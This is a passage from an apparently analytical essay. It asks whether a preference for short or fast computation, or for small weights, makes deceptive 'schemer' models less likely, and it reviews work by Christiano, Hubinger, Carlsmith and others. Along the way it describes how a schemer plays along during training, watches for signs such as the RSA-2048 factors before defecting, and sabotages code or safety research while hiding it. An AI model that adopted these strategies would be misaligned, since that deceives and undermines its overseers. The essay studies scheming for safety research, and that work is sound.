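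If scheming needs this kind of planning, depth is a serious obstacle to it. But the result concerns the hardest cases of ever larger problems, and a schemer may face a much easier one. The difficulty depends heavily on whether outcomes are random. Suppose there are 1,000 states, the agent can move from any state to any other, and every move has a known reward and a guaranteed outcome. Working backwards from the end of a 1,024-step plan takes 1,024 rounds, one per step. In each round, a circuit adds each move's reward to the best total available after it (one level) and picks the best of 1,000 options (ten levels), so the total depth is 11,264.

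A parallel method first finds the best two-step route between every pair of states, then combines those into the best four-step routes, then eight-step routes, reaching 1,024 steps after ten rounds, or 110 levels. Each round takes about a billion additions, one for every combination of start, midpoint and end, so the method reduces depth by using far more gates. It fails when outcomes are uncertain, because the best action at the midpoint depends on which state has been reached by chance.

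Another, simpler reason to doubt that depth is much of an obstacle is that the inference to "play along" is short. Training changes models that score badly, and a changed model may no longer pursue its present goal, so a good score protects that goal. A model that represents these facts needs only a few steps to reach the conclusion, none of which requires comparing thousands of possible futures, and it could even store the conclusion. Working out how to get a good score may take deep planning, but the aligned model has to do that too. In the running example the two models share a planner, so a network too shallow to run the planner could implement neither model.

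Current models can do considerable reasoning without writing it down. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites a demonstration that GPT-6 Astra solves complex reasoning tasks this way.

Deciding when to stop playing along looks harder. The schemer would have to judge whether it is still in training, whether anyone would notice, and whether a better opportunity is likely to come later. These questions involve chance and long-term planning, so they resemble the problem that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied. But a cautious schemer doesn't need the best possible answer. It could play along unless it sees one of a few strong signs that training is over. It would miss many opportunities to pursue its own goal, but it could check for all the signs in parallel, which would take very little depth.

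## Whether the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive

The running example stipulates the gate counts of two circuits, but a third circuit might do the same job with fewer gates than either. If training always returned the smallest circuit that does well, we would need to know whether that circuit could be a schemer, not which of the two in the example is smaller.

Paul Christiano raised this problem in *Open question* (Christiano, 2018). He called a system a "daemon" if it has its own goals and predicts well because that happens to serve them, for example because it has realized that only good predictors survive. Christiano was fairly convinced that Solomonoff induction would produce daemons, which he attributed to "too much compute". He suspected that selecting only for computational efficiency would not produce them.

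### Replacing the reasoning with its answer

A schemer reasons about whether it should predict well and concludes that it should. Christiano's intuition is that a smaller circuit could skip this reasoning and have the answer "yes" built in. It would solve the problem equally well and could never decide to predict badly.

The smallest circuit for a task provably can't be a very simple kind of schemer, in which one gate computes whether to play along and outputs 1 on every input in the task. Replacing that gate with a constant 1 would leave the circuit's answers to those inputs unchanged. It would also remove the gate, along with any gates that only fed into it, so the original circuit can't have been the smallest. By the same argument, no gate in a smallest circuit gives the same output on all of the task's inputs.

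In the running example, the replacement removes the 10,000 gates that do the schemer's extra reasoning. If the schemer's own goal had no other use, the 200 gates for that goal can be removed too. The remaining circuit is a planner that aims for a good score and has no further purpose. A schemer that stores its conclusion isn't the smallest circuit either, because a smallest circuit would leave out a goal that never affects the answers.

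In another description of the intuition, Christiano says that a daemon that solves the problem has to do the work of solving it, so the daemon already contains a circuit for that work. Choosing the smallest circuit amounts to considering every possible way of extracting that circuit.

*Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, a review of this line of research, conjectures more broadly that if a set of tasks doesn't require deception, then no program that reaches a given level of performance with the least computation is deceptive, whether one measures computation by maximum steps, average steps, circuit size or circuit depth. The conjecture is weaker for depth, because minimizing depth gives no reason to remove reasoning that runs in parallel. Abram Demski tried a similar argument for the speed prior in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018), but called it "very fake" and thought the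 problem was harder for the speed prior than for smallest circuits.

Christiano didn't think the question mattered much in itself, since nearly all realistic learning methods also strongly favour simplicity. He hoped answering it would produce ideas useful for more important problems.

### Obstacles to a general proof

The most serious difficulty Christiano names is that nobody has defined "daemon" precisely enough to prove anything about it. One commenter considered a definition under which a circuit contains a daemon if it does more optimization than its task requires. Suppose the task is to predict a powerful agent whose actions include some random errors. A small circuit won't memorize the errors, so it will predict an agent that pursues the same goals more efficiently than the real one. By this definition the smallest circuit contains a daemon, even though it has only left out the random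 errors.

Some tasks also involve simulating or modeling an agent. If the task is to simulate any given computer program for a fixed number of steps, the smallest circuit will simulate a scheming program whenever it receives one as input. A circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a game may have to model the opponent, who could behave differently in later games to exploit the predictor. Christiano expected that a theorem would have to exclude such cases by assuming the problem is "generic", another term that still needs a definition.

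The other difficulty is that a schemer's reasoning may be impossible to locate. The proof above relied on a single gate that held the conclusion. A schemer could spread that conclusion over thousands of gates that also do useful work or, in an extreme case, obfuscate it cryptographically. Then no efficient procedure can turn the schemer's circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem, which rules out most of the obvious strategies for a proof. A commenter objected that the procedure needn't be efficient, because the conjecture only requires that a smaller circuit exists. The objection is correct, but it doesn't show how to prove that one exists.

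### Upstream and downstream of the task

Wei Dai, another commenter, thought that too little computation could also produce daemons. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but early humans couldn't have worked out a good plan for doing so. Instead they acquired goals that used to lead to more descendants, such as eating tasty food and making friends. The smallest circuit that did as well as humans would presumably pursue the same goals, because that takes fewer gates than working out a plan. In a new environment, it would keep pursuing food and friends even if they no longer led to more descendants.

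Christiano agreed, and distinguished two kinds of daemon. An upstream daemon pursues something that leads to success at the task under training conditions, as food led to descendants in evolution. Downstream daemons, which include schemers, do the task as a means to something that success leads to, such as their own survival.

Christiano's intuition plausibly applies only to downstream daemons, which do the task as a means to some further goal. A smaller circuit can do the task without reasoning from that goal. But saving gates this way favors upstream daemons, which pursue a means to the intended goal as an end in itself. Reasoning from "leave descendants" to "eat" takes gates, so the smaller circuit has "eat" built in and never represents "leave descendants". Selecting for small circuits could therefore remove schemers and still produce models with the wrong goal.

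Christiano considered upstream daemons much more likely but easier to deal with. Developers can test a model in a wide range of situations and retrain it where its goal differs from theirs. A downstream daemon is harder to catch this way because it looks for the first chance to defect unnoticed. Christiano also warned that the distinction isn't sharp, since people usually describe daemons as starting out upstream and becoming downstream as they improve.

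### Hubinger's construction

Hubinger replied in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), based on research done at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. It builds on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which analysed learned models that are themselves optimizers. In Hubinger's reply, the optimizer is a circuit that does its own machine learning. Given a task, it searches for a policy and then runs it.

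Each task T is a Markov decision process with its own states, actions, starting-state probabilities, transitions and rewards. A policy π specifies an action for every state, and V_T(π) is its expected total reward on T. The argument has two assumptions about a set of N tasks.

Assumption 1: Among circuits whose average score over the N tasks is at least B, the smallest one works by searching for a good policy for the task at hand and then running that policy. Hubinger calls this circuit π_learn. It satisfies

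(1/N) × sum of V_T(π_learn) over the N tasks ≥ B

Assumption 2: On one of the tasks, T_bad, the search finds a policy that behaves deceptively in at least one state.

Hubinger then merges the N tasks into a single task, T*. Its states are all the states of the original tasks, kept separate. An episode begins by picking one of the tasks, each with probability 1/N, and then a starting state with that task's own probabilities. From there, the actions, transitions and rewards are those of the chosen task, and the episode never crosses into another one. The expected score of any policy π on T* is therefore

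V_T*(π) = (1/N) × sum of V_T(π) over the N tasks

So a circuit scores at least B on T* exactly when its average score over the N tasks is at least B. The smallest circuit for T* is therefore π_learn. Since the states of T* include those of T_bad, π_learn behaves deceptively in at least one state of T*.

If both assumptions hold, there is at least one task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively. The result doesn't show how common such tasks are. The schemer is the policy that π_learn finds on T_bad, not π_learn itself. As Hubinger points out, π_learn is in a sense trying its best to find and run a policy that solves the problem.

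This is also why replacing a gate with a constant doesn't help. π_learn uses the same gates to run a different policy on each task. A gate that carries the schemer's "yes" on T_bad may carry part of an image classifier's calculation on another task, in which case its output varies and the circuit needs it. A circuit can also fail a task and still have a high average score. With 1,000 tasks worth at most one point each, failing T_bad completely lowers the average by at most 0.001.

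Christiano later wrote that he found the argument a "reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof works for any property. A commenter pointed out that it never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so one could replace the word with "turns left in some state" and every step would remain valid. The proof requires only that the smallest circuit for the whole set has the property on at least one task in the set, and it doesn't use the fact that π_learn performs a search.

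The converse is trivial, because a single task is a set with one member. The commenter concluded that Hubinger had shown that two open problems are equivalent: whether the smallest circuit for some set of tasks can be deceptive, and whether the smallest circuit for some single task can be. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be made much more general, and explained that the part about search is meant to make the assumptions plausible.

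The case against Christiano's conjecture therefore depends on how plausible its assumptions are. In support of the first, Hubinger argues that people themselves use machine learning to classify images from examples, so it may well be the most efficient way. Hubinger also quotes a 2019 paper by Ortega and others, according to which a learner of limited capacity can learn a learning algorithm even if nobody set it that task. A commenter objected that Ortega and the others don't discuss whether the trained model itself performs a search. Hubinger accepted that their proof is narrower, but replied that a learning algorithm is a kind of search algorithm.

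### Searching for a policy or building it in

Another commenter found the first assumption strange. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write the finished program, but the smallest circuit may be one that nobody knows how to find. If minimizing size removes a schemer's unnecessary reasoning, it should also remove the search and leave only its result. A circuit for several tasks could first identify the task and then run the right policy for it.

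Hubinger replied that the smallest circuit probably does store a separate policy for each task when there are few tasks. But each new task adds another policy, while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so with enough tasks the learning algorithm must be smaller than the stored policies.

Some invented numbers show when this happens. Suppose each policy takes 10,000 gates and the search tests 1,000 candidate policies on 100 examples each. A circuit needs separate gates for every test:

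1,000 × 100 × 10,000 = 1 billion gates

Storing one policy per task takes fewer gates than search for up to about 100,000 tasks. If the stored policies have 9,000 of their 10,000 gates in common, each new task adds 1,000 gates, and storage takes fewer gates than search for up to about a million tasks. Larger policies don't change either threshold if they share the same proportion of their gates, because storage and search then grow by the same factor.

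There can be far more than a million tasks if the task description is part of the input. Twenty labelled examples, each with 10 bits of data and a one-bit label, can occur in 2^220 combinations, too many to store a policy for each. Hubinger's own example is finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, a bowl-shaped function with no false minima. Hubinger doubted that anything could do much better than a method like gradient descent on a large enough set of such functions.

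The commenter agreed that a table can't handle infinitely many inputs, but expected the best solution to be a combination of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. I think this is the stronger objection, because not every learning algorithm searches through policies that could be schemers. A circuit can classify a new image by finding the most similar labelled image and copying its label, and gradient descent on a convex function searches through numbers. The first assumption easily rules out full lookup tables, but the second holds only if the search covers policies complex enough to have long-term goals and understand their situation. Hubinger's examples don't show that the smallest circuit for any task would search through such policies.

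### Fast searches and the policies they find

If the smallest circuit does search through such policies, the ones it finds need not be small, because minimizing the circuit's size only reduces the computation the search needs. In Hubinger's account, the fastest search procedure doesn't produce the fastest model. *Musings on the Speed Prior* adds that this procedure will favour whatever it can reach most easily, which is likely to be an algorithm with a short specification.

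The running example shows how large this effect could be. A search that tries goals in order of length and stops at the first policy that does well would reach the schemer's 20-bit goal within about 2 million candidates, but the aligned model's 60-bit goal only after more than 10^18. Testing each candidate takes gates, so a search that ends at the schemer needs a far smaller circuit. The aligned model itself is 9,600 gates smaller than the schemer, but this difference is negligible in comparison.

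A real search would use the data as a guide, which would reduce the contrast. The example also assumes the 40-bit gap that critics of the simplicity argument dispute. If an aligned model can refer to the goal of training almost as briefly as a schemer refers to its own, there is little reason to expect a search that uses little compute to reach the schemer first. Hubinger's second assumption is therefore open to the same doubts as the original simplicity argument. Hubinger presents the construction as a reduction, in which the safety of smallest circuits depends on the safety of fast training procedures.

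The remaining problem, which researchers call "forwarding", is how to make a preference for small or fast algorithms apply to the searches that a model runs internally. Hubinger asks which training processes produce models that would use the same training process themselves. *Musings on the Speed Prior* notes that a preference for short programs may have the same problem, because the simplest search procedure needn't use the same measure of simplicity as the original preference.

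### Attempts to pass the preference on

*Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* reviews several approaches that James Lucassen tried that year. One starts from dovetailing, a search that adds new programs to a list in batches and runs every program on the list for a few more steps in each round. The ratio of new programs to steps determines how the search trades program length against running time. Lucassen looked for a ratio at which an outer preference with a given trade-off would select a search with the same trade-off.

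The behaviour was too discontinuous for this to work, partly because similar ratios can have very different description lengths. If one adds the base-2 logarithms of both numbers, 1/2 takes about 1 bit to specify and 50/101 takes about 12, although the two searches would be almost identical.

Another approach allows each gate to feed into only one other gate, which makes the circuit a tree. Separate parts of the circuit then can't share gates. If the part that solves one subtask were larger than necessary, replacing it with a smaller one would shrink the whole circuit, so minimizing the whole also minimizes every part. But a circuit that checks whether 1,024 bits contain an odd number of ones, by combining them in pairs, has 4,092 NAND gates, and copying every shared gate to turn it into a tree increases that to about 60 million. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* reports that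 trees aren't expressive enough for interesting problems.

Lucassen also considered making the inner search explicit. The model would declare whether it was answering directly or handing over to another algorithm, and developers would penalize only the running time of the algorithm that finally answers. But if the model sees the question before handing over, it can work out the answer without penalty and hand over to a program that only prints it. Hiding the question prevents this, but then the model can't choose an algorithm to suit the question.

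*Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* proposes measuring the final algorithm's running time without the model's cooperation. Suppose a model runs for a million steps, and the last 10,000 belong to the algorithm its search has settled on. Developers would train modified copies of the model to give the best different answer they can within a shorter time limit. By varying the limit, they would look for the step at which the final algorithm starts. They would then subtract the steps before it from the total and penalize only the remainder.

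This takes about log₂(10,000) + 1, or roughly 14, additional training processes every time the developers evaluate the model's loss on a task. The proposal's author offers it as a theoretical example and concedes that it requires far too much computation to use. It also fails if the model alternates between running many candidate policies, because there is then no single point at which the final one starts. Finally, it assumes that the extra training does not change the order of the search.

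Complexity theory also gives a reason not to expect training to always find the smallest circuit. A polynomial-time method that did this for any function would break private-key cryptography. Training might still come close to the smallest circuit, but that may not be enough to rule out the schemer, which in the running example is less than 0.1% larger than the aligned model.

### Rewarding safe inner searches

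Christiano responded to Hubinger's construction by asking whether the preference for small circuits had caused the deception or was an "innocent bystander". In the construction, an ordinary search inside the circuit finds the schemer. If some way of penalizing computation made searches safe, and these searches performed as well as ordinary ones, developers could try to reward the model for using them internally too.

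Christiano's example is a model that forecasts events too far in the future for anyone to check. Internally, it trains an inner model on a small data set and reports the inner model's forecast. A human evaluator, with help from AI systems, has to judge this forecast, and the best evidence for it is that the inner model did well on the small data set. Suppose a safe search for an inner model would have found a different one, which did equally well on that data but makes another forecast. An evaluator who understands why the search is safe will trust the safe search's forecast more. The outer model then gets a better score for searching safely, so training pushes it to do so.

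For this to work, the evaluator has to know how the model arrived at its forecast. The incentive also exists only where the evaluator's judgement affects the score. If a model is trained to predict the next token, the actual text determines its score, and a schemer that predicts it correctly does as well as the product of a safe search. Developers would have to evaluate the search as well as the answer.

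Christiano considered it "totally unclear" whether a preference for less computation could be applied recursively in this way, but he thought the idea plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample shouldn't put researchers off such approaches.

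## How much computation is worth one bit of goal

In the running example, the schemer's goal is 40 bits shorter than the aligned model's, but the schemer runs for 10 more steps. Which model is simpler overall depends on how many bits of description one step of computation is worth. At least two authors have tried to weigh the shorter goal against the extra computation. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous post, compares three short programs. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs*, estimates how much of a large network the goal's description and the extra computation each take up. Both conclude that the extra computation probably matters more than the simpler goal, but both conclusions depend on this exchange rate, which nobody has measured.

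### Three programs

The post assumes that every model learns during training that it is in training and that there is a world outside. All three programs share this knowledge, as well as a search procedure that tries out possible actions and keeps the best one. They differ in how they get their goals:

- The honest program stores a procedure that gives it a suitable goal for the current task. The goal only has to fit the training tasks, so the program may still go wrong elsewhere.
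- The simple deceptive program stores the simplest long-term goal there is. On every task, it works out that doing well now will let it pursue this goal later, and then works out what the task rewards.
- The fast deceptive program stores both goals and a check for whether it is still in training. For example, it could look for the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that developers presumably can't factor it and so can't fake this sign. Until the sign appears, the program pursues the training goal.

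In the running example, the aligned model corresponds to the honest program, and the schemer corresponds to the simple deceptive program. In the table below, S is the length of the shared parts and P is the time needed to plan for the task itself. For any other part, c is its length and t is its running time.

| Program | Length | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | S + c(training goal) | P + t(training goal) |
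| Simple deceptive | S + c(simple goal) + c(combine) | P + t(combine) + t(find) + t(outside) |
| Fast deceptive | S + c(training goal) + c(simple goal) + c(check) | P + t(training goal) + t(check) |

"Combine" turns the task and the outside world into a single planning problem, "find" derives the training goal from general knowledge, and "outside" plans for the world beyond training.

The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, so the honest one is favored at any exchange rate between length and computation. Like the schemers in Christiano's argument about circuits, the deceptive program contains a smaller program that does equally well in training. The margin may be narrow, though, and there are many possible secret goals. If the secret goal takes 20 bits and the check 10, a preference that halves a program's probability for each extra bit makes the fast deceptive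 program about a billionth as likely as the honest one. With 1,024 secret goals of that length, the group is about a millionth as likely. If no goal or check has a code that is the beginning of another's, even all possible secret goals and checks together can't be more likely than the honest program, because their combined weights add up to at most one.

The simple deceptive program is harder to rule out. It is shorter than the honest program if c(training goal) is greater than c(simple goal) + c(combine), but it takes longer to run. The post uses a function g to convert length into time, and argues that training can favour the simple deceptive program only if

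g(c(training goal)) > t(find)

The space saved by not storing the training goal must be worth more than the time spent working it out. (The post prints the inequality the other way round, but its argument only works in this direction.) One of the omitted terms counts against the honest program, although the post says they all favour it. That term is t(training goal), the time the honest program takes to run its stored procedure. In the running example, which states the net differences, the condition again requires a step to be worth less than 4 bits.

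### Storing a fact or working it out again

The post claims that, for most reasonable exchange rates between computation and bits, storing a useful fact counts as simpler than deriving it again each time. Its main reason is that deriving the fact involves searching through other candidates, which storing it avoids. Chess programs provide some support, since programmers keep finding better rules of thumb, and a program without a few years' worth of them would need far more computing power to play as well. The post calls this intuition vague and invites improvements.

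The claim depends heavily on how one counts running time. Suppose a program needs a 20-bit fact and can find it only by testing all 2^20 possibilities, at one step each. If every step adds a fixed number of bits to the complexity, storing the fact gives a lower total whenever that number is above about 0.00002. Levin complexity instead adds the logarithm of the running time. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 steps, the search multiplies the running time by about 106, which adds only 6.7 bits, compared with 20 bits for storing the fact. In general, if we ignore the code for the search, blind search gives a lower Levin complexity than storage whenever one test takes clearly less time than the rest of the program.

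A fixed-size network usually can't make that trade. If it has room for 10,500 steps and the task takes 10,000, it has 500 left for search. At one step per test, that is enough to check the 256 possibilities for an 8-bit fact, but not the 512 for a 9-bit one. A schemer in such a network needs a faster way to find the training goal, such as looking it up in its world model.

A commenter on the post argued that this lookup takes almost no extra time, because planning for the task already involves finding out what the task rewards. The author answered that an honest program could then use the same lookup instead of storing the training goal, if its goal were to find out what the task rewards and do it. A chatbot with this goal would find that customers want polite service and provide it. A chatbot with the goal of making paperclips would find the same thing, but before providing polite service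 it would also have to work out that doing what its overseers want now lets it make more paperclips later. The commenter objected that a simple goal such as making paperclips might still be shorter, but eventually agreed that the deceptive program must be either slower or more complex.

Suppose the aligned model in the running example needs only 22 bits for a goal of this kind and 5 steps to look up what the task rewards. The schemer is then 2 bits shorter and 5 steps slower, so the aligned model wins if a step is worth more than 0.4 bits, a tenth of the original threshold. Under Levin complexity, the schemer would still be ahead by slightly less than 2 bits.

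### Carlsmith's percentages

Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers and just under 10,000 serial steps per input. A schemer needs at least 10 steps to decide to play along, and only then starts working towards a good score, so the extra reasoning takes up about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into the task. The running example uses the same step counts.

Carlsmith estimates how many weights a schemer could save by having a simpler goal, based on the space a concept takes up. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes at most about a million weights. A schemer whose goal takes a single weight would then save at most 999,999 weights, or about 0.0001% of the network. Carlsmith considers this estimate conservative and finds it strange to expect such a small saving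 to outweigh 0.1% of the computation.

The saving is probably much smaller, because a schemer has to understand honesty anyway and can only save on making it a goal. Carlsmith estimates this saving by supposing that the model has 2^50 concepts. A 50-bit label can tell them apart, so at one weight per bit, pointing at a concept takes about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

Assuming 2^50 concepts is extremely generous, since that is about a thousand times the number of weights. With a million concepts, 20 bits would be enough to label each one. But a training goal may involve several concepts, as in Carlsmith's example of following instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way. If that goal took five 50-bit labels, a schemer could save up to 250 weights.

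### What the percentages assume

Whether 0.1% of the computation matters more than 0.0001% of the weights depends on how many weights one step of computation is worth. If 1% of the computation is worth 1% of the weights, each of the 10,000 steps is worth 100 million weights. The aligned model would be favored over the schemer even if a step were worth far less. On Carlsmith's higher estimate of how many weights the schemer saves, a step has to be worth more than about 100,000 weights, and on the lower estimate, more than 5.

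The next table converts the higher estimate into bits at 8 bits per weight, and keeps the lower one at 50 bits.

| Charge for time | Cost of 10 extra steps | If the goal saves 50 bits | If the goal saves 8 million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, as in Levin complexity | 0.0014 bits | Schemer ahead | Schemer ahead |
| 1 bit per step | 10 bits | Schemer ahead | Schemer ahead |
| 10 bits per step | 100 bits | Aligned model ahead | Schemer ahead |
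| 100 million weights per step | 8 billion bits | Aligned model ahead | Aligned model ahead |

So Carlsmith's figures don't support his conclusion by themselves. Under a logarithmic charge, a schemer wins if its goal saves even one bit.

There is still a good case for comparing percentages if resources matter because they help a model score well. The anonymous post cites a 2021 study by Jones of simple board games, in which a player with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two thirds of the time. Doubling the computing power again would presumably bring a similar improvement. If this pattern holds for very small differences, a player with 0.1% less computing power wins about 49.975% of games instead of 50%. Extra weights probably have diminishing returns too. If a 1% increase in either resource helps about equally, losing 0.1% of the computation hurts about a thousand times as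 much as losing 0.0001% of the weights.

Comparing percentages in this way amounts to taking the logarithm of both resources. Levin complexity gives the opposite answer because it takes the logarithm of running time only and counts every bit of length in full. Counting length this way makes sense if we care about the share of weight settings that compute a function. But running time doesn't affect that share, so this reasoning doesn't support Levin complexity either.

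The 0.1% figure also assumes that the schemer's extra reasoning occupies the whole network while it runs. Carlsmith acknowledges that the calculation may not apply to models that do some of this reasoning in parallel with the task. If the reasoning occupied only 1% of the network's width for those 10 steps, it would use 0.001% of the computation. Serial steps may not be very scarce in any case. *Musings on the Speed Prior* cites scaling research that found that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well.

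If each layer in a network like Carlsmith's has its own weights and uses each of them once per input, more computation takes up more weights, and 10 of the 10,000 steps correspond to one layer of about a billion weights. Extra reasoning that took up the whole layer would use a thousand times as many weights as the schemer could save on its goal, even by the higher estimate. Reasoning that took up only a ten-thousandth of the layer would use 100,000 weights, which is a tenth of the higher estimate but 2,000 times the lower one.

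### Whether extra reasoning needs its own weights

Hubinger assumes in his simplicity argument that the schemer's extra reasoning needs no weights of its own, but Carlsmith doubts this. If pointing at a concept takes only 50 weights, even a small number of extra weights would cancel the schemer's advantage. In Gemma 3 1B, a neuron that reads all 1,152 numbers representing a token has 1,152 incoming weights. If the extra reasoning needed one such neuron of its own, and only 5% of those weights had to have particular values, that would be about 58 weights, more than the 50 needed to point at a concept.

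The planner may also have to be more capable. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes turning a model's existing goals into long-term ones as a short and simple modification. Kirk questioned this in his comment on the talk, because the model can only pursue long-term goals if its world model and planner can handle the distant future. Some goals also don't extend naturally to the long term. For example, a model might learn to start wrapping up its work to present it to a human, which makes sense only near the end of a task. If all training tasks are short, an aligned model may not need long-term planning, in which case only the schemer would need weights for it.

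A limit on computation can also shrink the schemer's advantage from having a shorter goal. Suppose a world model contained little more than the laws of physics, and the network derived everything else as it ran, including what its developers want. An aligned model would then have no stored concept of the training goal to point to, so it might have to store the whole goal. This is the best case for the schemer under description length, which doesn't count the time needed to derive human wishes from physics. But a network with 10,000 steps can't do that derivation for every input, so it has to store concepts such as honesty, which an aligned model can also point to. Limiting computation therefore weakens the simplicity argument even without a penalty for the schemer's extra reasoning.

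One commenter on the anonymous post rejected the division into planner and goal, because nobody knows how to make gradient descent produce a general planner with interchangeable goals. The author replied that a goal made of many rules of thumb would take even more space, which would strengthen the case against a program that stores two goals. A model with only one set of rules, suited to some other goal, would initially lack the rules it needs to do well in training.

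Carlsmith makes a similar point with two people who stack bricks for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it for money to spend on paperclips. If they are equally clever, Carlsmith expects the first to be better at it, because that person's tastes and habits all concern bricks. He finds the argument speculative and gives it little weight, but it suggests that reasoning about why a task is worth doing may be a poor substitute for task-specific skills.

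### Storing the conclusion

If a schemer stores the conclusion that it should do well in training, using the 15 bits assumed earlier, it keeps most of its lead in description length. But Carlsmith notes that once the stored conclusion produces the good behaviour, training may fix it in place and remove the goal that led to it. A schemer that derives the conclusion every time would score badly without its goal, so training preserves some goal of that kind. If the conclusion is stored, the goal does not affect the score, so anything else that changes the weights, such as a penalty on large weights, can erode the goal.

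In the running example, removing the schemer's 20-bit goal leaves a program of S + 15 bits that tries to do well in training for no further reason. This program is shorter than both the schemer and the aligned model. It isn't a schemer, though it might be dangerous in other ways, because a high score isn't always what developers want. So if the conclusion fits into 15 bits, description length favours this third model, and the fact that the schemer is 40 bits shorter than the aligned model doesn't show that training would produce a schemer.

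A model could also store the conclusion outside its weights, in a memory that lasts between tasks, without adding anything to its program. If reading the memory takes one step, the aligned model wins only if a step is worth more than 40 bits, instead of 4. The anonymous post accepts that a speed prior may have no effect on a model with such a memory, because the model can spread the computation for a thought over all its later tasks, and recommends that developers avoid this kind of memory. Carlsmith thinks that a conclusion in memory begins to resemble one in the weights and so may count as added complexity, but allows that there could be important differences. One difference is that training adjusts the weights directly, while the contents of the memory depend on what the model writes.

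### Checks that a schemer has to repeat

Even if a schemer stores its decision to play along, it still has to recognize when to stop. Each new input could be a real opportunity to act on its own goal or a test its developers designed to look like one, and the schemer can't store the answer in advance.

It is unclear how much computation this takes. Carlsmith says the people most worried about schemers tend to expect the checks to be easy, at least for a sophisticated model. He finds this less plausible for models only somewhat better than humans, and compares their situation to planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police keep trying to trick people into breaking the law. A schemer could save effort by waiting for an unmistakable sign, such as the factors of RSA-2048, but such a sign may never appear, and if the wait is long, the schemer's own work might help developers secure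 their systems.

Some schemers might also work against their developers during training, for example by putting hidden weaknesses into code or deliberately doing safety research badly. They would need to hide the sabotage and keep their excuses consistent. A murderer similarly has to invent a story that nothing contradicts, while an innocent person only has to remember where they were. Carlsmith expects this kind of sabotage to make scheming take considerably more computation, but a model can scheme without it. The extra computation may also be small if the model is far more capable than its overseers, as when an adult bluffs children in a game.

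Suppose the repeated checks in the running example take 100 steps, in addition to the 10 for deciding to play along. With a linear penalty, the aligned model then has the lower total complexity if each step adds more than 40/110 bits, or about 0.36, instead of 4. A logarithmic penalty adds only about 0.016 bits for all 110 steps.

### Differences too small to matter

All these comparisons assume that training responds to very small differences. Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how far training lets a model fall short of the best possible score. He thinks other influences, such as how much space a model has for written reasoning or how early developers stop training, could easily outweigh effects on the order of 0.1% of the computation or 0.0001% of the weights. The arguments about simplicity and speed would then cancel out, and one's estimate of how likely schemers are would depend on how likely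 they seemed beforehand.

To compare the two effects roughly, suppose that saving a given percentage of the network changes the average score by the same percentage of the typical variation between training samples. Averaging over n samples reduces random variation by a factor of √n, so a 0.1% effect takes about a million samples to detect, and a 0.0001% effect takes about a trillion. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, so even the smaller effect might just be detectable. But if a schemer saves only a twenty-billionth of the network, detecting the effect would take about 4 × 10^20 samples, far more than any training run uses.

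A commenter on Hubinger's talk asked whether two or four times as much pressure against deception would make a difference, and Hubinger replied that this amounts to only one or two bits. He would be surprised if schemers and other models were that close overall, in either direction, in almost any training setup.

Carlsmith also argues that training could overcome a very large initial advantage for schemers. Even if there were 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal, 100 updates that each ruled out half of the remaining goals would be enough, and a training run makes many millions of updates. But an update can rule out schemer goals only if schemers score worse, so further updates can't distinguish schemers from other models if the extra reasoning doesn't lower the score.

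Developers can try to make the extra reasoning harder. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, having them plan in writing that people can read, and setting traps that are harder to recognize. The anonymous post proposes starting with a few runs of the network per action and adding more until the model performs well. The honest program needs less time than the simple deceptive one, so it should succeed first.

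This works only if the increases are small. If developers raised the limit in the running example from 9,950 steps to 10,050, they would skip the ten-step window in which only the aligned model fits. Developers do have a reason to keep the limit low, since allowing more time per task leaves less of the budget for other tasks. With a budget of a million runs, going from 10 to 11 runs per task reduces the number of training tasks from 100,000 to about 90,900. But even that one extra run gives the model 10% more computation, and the added computation is a hundred times what the schemer needs to decide to play along.

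## Which of these measures trained networks follow

Developers use gradient descent to reduce a network's error, without specifying how to trade program length against computation steps. Any preference for short programs or small circuits therefore has to come from the way networks and training work. The weight norm is a number that summarizes how large a network's weights are. Training usually keeps it low because developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each update. One recent theorem connects a low weight norm to small circuits, and another connects it to short programs.

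### Small weights and small circuits

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. The weights are real numbers, layers don't share them, and the network can be as wide and deep as necessary. A Boolean circuit can't compute a real-valued function exactly, so Jacot asks how many gates it needs to approximate one to within ε. The theory works best for hard functions, where halving the error can take more than four times as many gates. Language appears to be well within this range, judging by how slowly the error of language models falls with more data.

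Jacot's norm gives a weight more importance if the output depends more on it. A simplified version is

R = sum over all weights of |weight| × (change in output per unit change in that weight)

If R is small, we can remove most of the network. Suppose we delete weights at random, making influential weights less likely to be deleted, and enlarge the remaining weights to compensate. Jacot estimates with a rough calculation that about R²/ε² connections are then enough to keep the error near ε. With R = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is a million connections, even if the network started with a trillion. A network with so few connections is easy to turn into a small circuit.

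A circuit can also be converted into a network. Taking the smaller of two numbers implements AND, taking the larger implements OR, and changing the sign implements NOT. Each operation needs only a few neurons.

Translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so minimizing the norm guarantees only a circuit whose gate count is at most the square of the smallest possible, up to constants. The aligned model in the running example has 10,000,600 gates and the schemer has 10,010,200. The square of either number is about 10^14, so we can't use the theorem to determine which of the two has the smaller norm. Jacot shows that the gap is much narrower for functions composed of smooth steps, but even a guarantee to within a factor of two would be far too coarse to distinguish circuits that differ in size by 0.1%.

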